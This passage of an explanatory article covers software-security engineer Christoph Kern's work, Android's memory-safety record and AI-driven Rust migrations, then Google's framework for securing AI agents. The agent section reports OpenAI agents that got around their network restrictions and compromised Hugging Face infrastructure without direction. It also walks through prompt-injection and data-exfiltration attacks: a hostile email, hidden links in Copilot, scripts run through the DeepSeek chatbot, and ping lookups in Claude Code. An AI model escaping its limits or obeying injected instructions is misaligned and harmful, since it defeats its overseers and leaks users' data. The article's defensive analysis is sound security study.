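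A programmer can also defeat `TrustedSqlString` without any special language feature, by keeping a table of constants, one for each character, and using it to rebuild a user's input. The compiler would accept the result because every piece is a constant. Kern says this has not been a significant problem at Google, since such code is so obviously inappropriate that a trusted colleague is very unlikely to write it. But types like this are meant for well-intentioned programmers who make mistakes. He does not recommend relying on them where programmers might be malicious, as on a cloud service that runs customers' programs.

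### The evidence from Android

Kern's main evidence on memory safety comes from Android, whose developers began to favor memory-safe languages for new code around 2019. Memory-safety flaws fell from 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 percent in 2024. Vander Stoep (2025) reports in *Rust in Android* that the share dropped below 20 percent in 2025, the latest year with published figures.

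Most of the existing code was still in C and C++ while this happened. In his April talk *Memory Safety at Scale*, Rebert (2026) attributes such declines partly to the "half-life" of vulnerabilities. Engineers gradually find and fix the flaws in old code, so if new code adds few, the total falls without a rewrite.

As with the XSS reports, a falling share is weak evidence by itself, and the rate per line of code is a better measure. Android's engineers have found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Rust, and they found it before it reached a public release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical rate of about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++. A rate based on one flaw is imprecise, and researchers have had less time to examine the Rust code. But even if the Rust code contained 50 more flaws, its rate would be about a hundredth of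 the older code's.

The switch to Rust does not seem to have slowed the programmers down. Vander Stoep found that Rust changes spent about 25 percent less time in review than C++ changes, and that the team undid medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes of similar size. The programmers were not randomly assigned to a language, though many worked in both.

### Automated rewriting by late 2026

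In 2024 Kern told OpenSSF that the vast majority of existing C++ would stay in use until the end of its natural life, unless machine learning brought a breakthrough in automated rewriting. As of late 2026, AI agents can rewrite large programs. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Toub (2026) describes a port that produced 800,000 lines of production Rust, and says a rewrite of this size would have cost too much before agents. Agents also converted Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, from 535,000 lines of Zig to Rust in 11 days, according to Botmonster Tech's *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (2026).

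The published results for C and C++ are smaller. Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* describes using AI to rewrite giflib, a C library for GIF images, in Rust. The engineers used differential fuzzing, which runs the old and new versions on the same generated inputs and looks for differences in their behavior. The new version was as fast as the old one, but the AI's translations needed human oversight, according to InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026).

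Popescu, Gouveia and colleagues (2026), in *Cpp2Rust*, automatically translated two C++ programs, totaling 13,000 lines, into fully memory-safe Rust. One became only 2 percent slower, but the other, which does many memory address calculations, became six times slower. A slowdown that large would rule out automatic translation for many programs written in C++ for speed.

Checking the result of an AI-driven migration is now often harder than producing it. In *Anthropic's Rust Rewrite Shows Where the Real Work in AI-Driven Migrations Lives*, Smith (2026) draws this conclusion from a migration that started from Python. The conclusion applies at least as much to old C++ code with few tests, where nobody may know exactly what the program is supposed to do.

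Kern's forecast therefore still holds, but the condition he attached to it is nearly met. Botmonster Tech notes that Linux, Windows, Android and Git are keeping their C code and adding Rust around it. Google's C++ codebase is hundreds of times the size of the GitHub project, but the company is preparing for large-scale rewriting. It has advertised for engineers to join a team called RustShift and build AI workflows that would convert large C and C++ codebases to Rust.

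In his April talk, Rebert suggested that the transition to memory safety might be complete in 2060, or in 2035 if AI speeds it up enough, and put a question mark after both dates. He expects parts of operating systems and open-source libraries to remain in C and C++ even after a "great rewrite". Rust would not remove every risk from the lowest layers of software, because code that controls hardware directly must perform operations that no language can check for safety.

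## The security of AI agents, 2025 to 2026

Safe Coding relies on a compiler to check a program before it runs. Much less of an AI agent's behavior can be checked in advance, because the model chooses each step as it works and may choose differently given the same input. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (2025), by Santiago Díaz, Kern and Kara Olive, describes how the company intends to secure agents.

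The abstract on Google Research's page calls this an "aspirational framework". The paper is short and reports no measurements, so it has nothing comparable to the bug counts from Kern's web work. Adam Shostack read it as a high-level threat model, a general account of what could go wrong, in *Google's approach to AI Agents* on the Shostack + Friends Blog.

### Two risks and three principles

The first risk is "rogue actions", which are unintended, harmful or against policy. Prompt injection is a major cause, but an agent can also take such actions without an attacker. If a user writes "email Mike about the project update", the agent may pick the wrong Mike and send him confidential plans. It may also misread a button on a complicated website and buy something.

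The second risk is that the agent discloses sensitive data. An attacker may get the agent to fetch private information and put it in something that looks harmless, such as the address of an image in its reply. When the user's browser tries to load the image, it sends the whole address, including the private information, to the attacker's server.

Cross-site scripting, the oldest problem in Kern's work, also affects AI agents. If an application displays an agent's reply without escaping it, the user's browser can run a script contained in the reply. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, several universities and other companies, describes such an attack on the DeepSeek chatbot. The attacker hid encoded JavaScript in a text file. When the chatbot processed the file in the victim's account, it decoded the script, which ran in the victim's browser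 and stole the token that kept the victim logged in. Escaping and sanitizing prevent this whether a person or a model wrote the text.

Díaz and colleagues propose three principles. The first is that every agent must have well-defined human controllers, whose instructions the system must reliably distinguish from any other text. An email assistant should follow instructions from its user, not from people who write to the user. It should also ask before doing anything critical or irreversible, such as deleting a large amount of data. An agent that serves a whole team needs its own identity and finer permissions, so that it doesn't open one member's files at another's request.

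The second principle is that an agent's powers must have limits. Security engineers have long tried to give each program only the permissions it needs. Díaz and colleagues want an agent's permissions to also depend on the user's current request. A research agent should never be able to alter financial accounts, and a general-purpose agent should lose the ability to delete files while it helps with creative writing. An agent's permissions should also have a maximum that it cannot raise, and users should be able to inspect and revoke whatever they have delegated.

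Finally, an agent's actions, and where possible its planning, must be observable. The system should log what the agent received, which tools it used and what it produced, because investigators need these records after an incident. Each tool should also have a description of whether it only reads information or changes something, so that automatic checks can recognize risky actions before an incident occurs.

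### A hostile email and two layers of defense

Google puts these principles into practice by combining fixed rules outside the model with defenses that rely on AI models' judgment. Fixed rules are predictable and engineers can test them, but they take little account of context and can block useful work. A model can consider context, but attackers can still fool it. Díaz and colleagues conclude that neither kind of defense is sufficient alone.

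Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarize the morning's messages. One message, apparently from a supplier, contains instructions for the assistant to find the latest contract and send it to an outside address.

The defenses that rely on models apply first. The application marks the message as outside material before passing it to the assistant's model. Developers have trained that model on many such attacks, so it should ignore the instruction and summarize the rest. A smaller "guard model" can also scan the message for language that looks like an instruction. If the assistant still plans to send the contract, another model can estimate how likely the plan is to end badly and flag it. But an attacker may find a wording that gets past all these defenses.

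In that case the assistant tries to use its email tool. A policy engine, which is ordinary software outside the model, intercepts the request. One example rule from Díaz and colleagues stops an agent from sending external email just after it has processed data from a known suspicious source, unless the user explicitly approves. If the rule applies, the engine stops the message and asks the user, who wanted only a summary and has good reason to refuse. The engine applies the rule however persuasive the hostile message is. A similar rule might block any purchase over $500 and require confirmation for those between $100 and $500.

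The email rule doesn't cover new senders, because they are not *known* suspicious sources. Google could treat all outside mail as suspicious, but then the engine would interrupt every time the user asked the assistant to read and answer a customer's question. Díaz and colleagues acknowledge that sending an email after reading a document can be either what the user wants or theft. The Frontier Model Forum's industry brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) also lists usability and user friction among the trade-offs of securing agents. Confirmation also fails if the user approves a request without understanding it.

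*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that sent private data out through a link, so a rule about outgoing email would not have applied. The hostile message also took effect only when the user asked for something like a summary. Copilot then searched for private data, encoded it, and hid it in an ordinary-looking link. When the user clicked the link, the data went to the attacker. Google's framework would have to catch this by checking the links in the reply when the application displays it.

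Engineers can also overlook a way for data to leave. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown domains, but not for `ping`, which tests whether another computer is reachable. Before `ping` contacts a computer, it looks up the computer's name. Instructions hidden in a code file could make the agent put a secret key into that name, and the lookup would carry the key to the attacker's server.

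The policy engine controls the agent's access to its tools much as Google's build tools, in Kern's earlier work, control ordinary code's access to `innerHTML`. But Safe Coding assumes well-intentioned programmers who make mistakes, whereas a model that follows an attacker's instructions will work toward the attacker's goal. The engine therefore has to withstand deliberate attempts to get around it.

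Google has published a demonstration of this part of the design. Help Net Security's *Google’s $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* describes it as an open-source agent that handles customer support and returns. Its developers assume someone could manipulate the agent, so software outside the model verifies the agent's actions, restricts the code it generates and blocks dangerous requests.

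### How far to trust the model

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* and *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) both list Kern as one of ten co-authors of CaMeL. Researchers from Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich proposed CaMeL in 2025 to defeat prompt injection by design.

In the position paper, Earlence Fernandes of the University of California, San Diego, Somesh Jha of the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Google, and their co-authors also argue that engineers should treat the model as untrusted, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs. In their view, a well-trained model may make attacks rarer, but the system's security should not depend on it.

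They compare prompt injection with SQL injection, but language models have no equivalent of the placeholder. Models can be trained to respect markers around outside text, but attackers have repeatedly got past this training. Fernandes and colleagues conjecture that persistent attackers will always find a way past such defenses.

Keeping instructions separate from data would not be enough. Agents often need to follow instructions they find while working, such as those in a service's documentation. An attacker can also do harm without giving any instructions. If a bill contains a false account number, an agent paying it may send the money to the wrong person while doing what its user asked.

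Other researchers put more weight on the model itself. In the same month as Kern's paper, Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) announced a white paper on how the company had made Gemini 2.5 its most secure family of models. It too began with an agent summarizing email. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that defenses within the model can substantially reduce successful attacks, while controls outside it take engineering work and can make the agent slower or less useful. A model that understood why summarizing email doesn't require sending a contract to a stranger would not need a rule against it, and would interrupt its user less often.

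They reply that instructions in ordinary language are often ambiguous, and that a model may behave differently from one run to the next or after a small change to its input. An attacker can also try many times. If a model resisted 99 percent of hostile messages, each independently of the others, an attacker who sent 100 would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The same arithmetic applies to careful web programmers. Training helps, but it is a poor last defense when one successful attack could expose a company's contracts.

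Controls outside the model can fail too. During internal training and evaluation at OpenAI, with some of the models' safeguards turned off, agents got around their network restrictions through a shared service for downloading software packages. They then compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without any outside attacker directing them. Fernandes and colleagues answer that the restrictions were incomplete, because the package service could make internet requests on the agents' behalf. That diagnosis seems right, but the incident also shows how hard it is to find every route out of a large system, even for a company that builds these agents.

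The paper analyzes 11 further attacks and argues that established security principles could have prevented them. The cases support the main point that existing products often gave agents more access than they needed and did too little to control where data went. However, saying that a principle could have prevented a past attack is easier than writing the right rules beforehand.

Kern's 2025 paper with Díaz is close to this position. It also sets firm limits outside the model and says that a model's judgment cannot provide absolute guarantees. It differs mainly in emphasis, because it gives models a regular role in handling situations that rule-writers did not foresee and accepts that protection there is less certain. Fernandes and colleagues also allow models to help, but want an independent check on every protected action.

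### Permissions that change with each task

The right rule for that check depends on what the user wants at the moment. The developer of an Android app can choose its permissions in advance because the app does a fixed set of things. An email assistant might summarize the mail at nine o'clock and answer customers at ten, and only the second task requires permission to send mail. The user asks for both in ordinary language, and the system has to work out the permissions from those requests.

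A language model could do this, but an attacker might fool it too. Fernandes and colleagues would rather translate the user's request into precise rules, verify the translation, and have ordinary software enforce the rules. Enforcing the rules is easier than verifying the translation, which nobody can yet do reliably. One difficulty is that a rule such as "do not share sensitive data" depends on what counts as sensitive. For example, a contract may be secret from a competitor but not from the customer who signed it.

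Kern's paper recommends permissions that follow the user's intent but does not explain how to derive them. Its fixed maximum helps to some extent. If a model can only remove permissions, an attacker who fools it still cannot exceed the maximum. But an assistant that handles all of someone's email must be able to read and send messages, which is enough to leak a contract.

Another option is to label data by its source and track the labels as the data moves through the system. This is harder than with Kern's `TrustedSqlString` because a language model mixes everything it reads, so a cautious system has to treat every output as possibly influenced by every input. Once the assistant has read a stranger's message, everything it writes carries the stranger's label, and the labels soon distinguish very little. Researchers are looking for ways to measure how much each input influenced the output.

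The problem was still open in October 2026, when Google Research published the post *Open and Emergent Problems in Agentic Privacy and Security*. In it, Eugene Bagdasarian and Marco Gruteser called for agents that understand and follow the norms of each situation, and outlined research at the system, model and user levels.

### Kern in 2026

Kern is still a Principal Software Engineer at Google. Google Research describes his main focus as "scalable, principled approaches to software security", which covers both his agent work and his earlier projects. His latest dated publication is the extended version of *Safe Coding*, from 7 November 2025. He does not appear to have published a paper or given a public talk in 2026, so his 2025 paper with Díaz and Olive is still the best guide to his views on agents.
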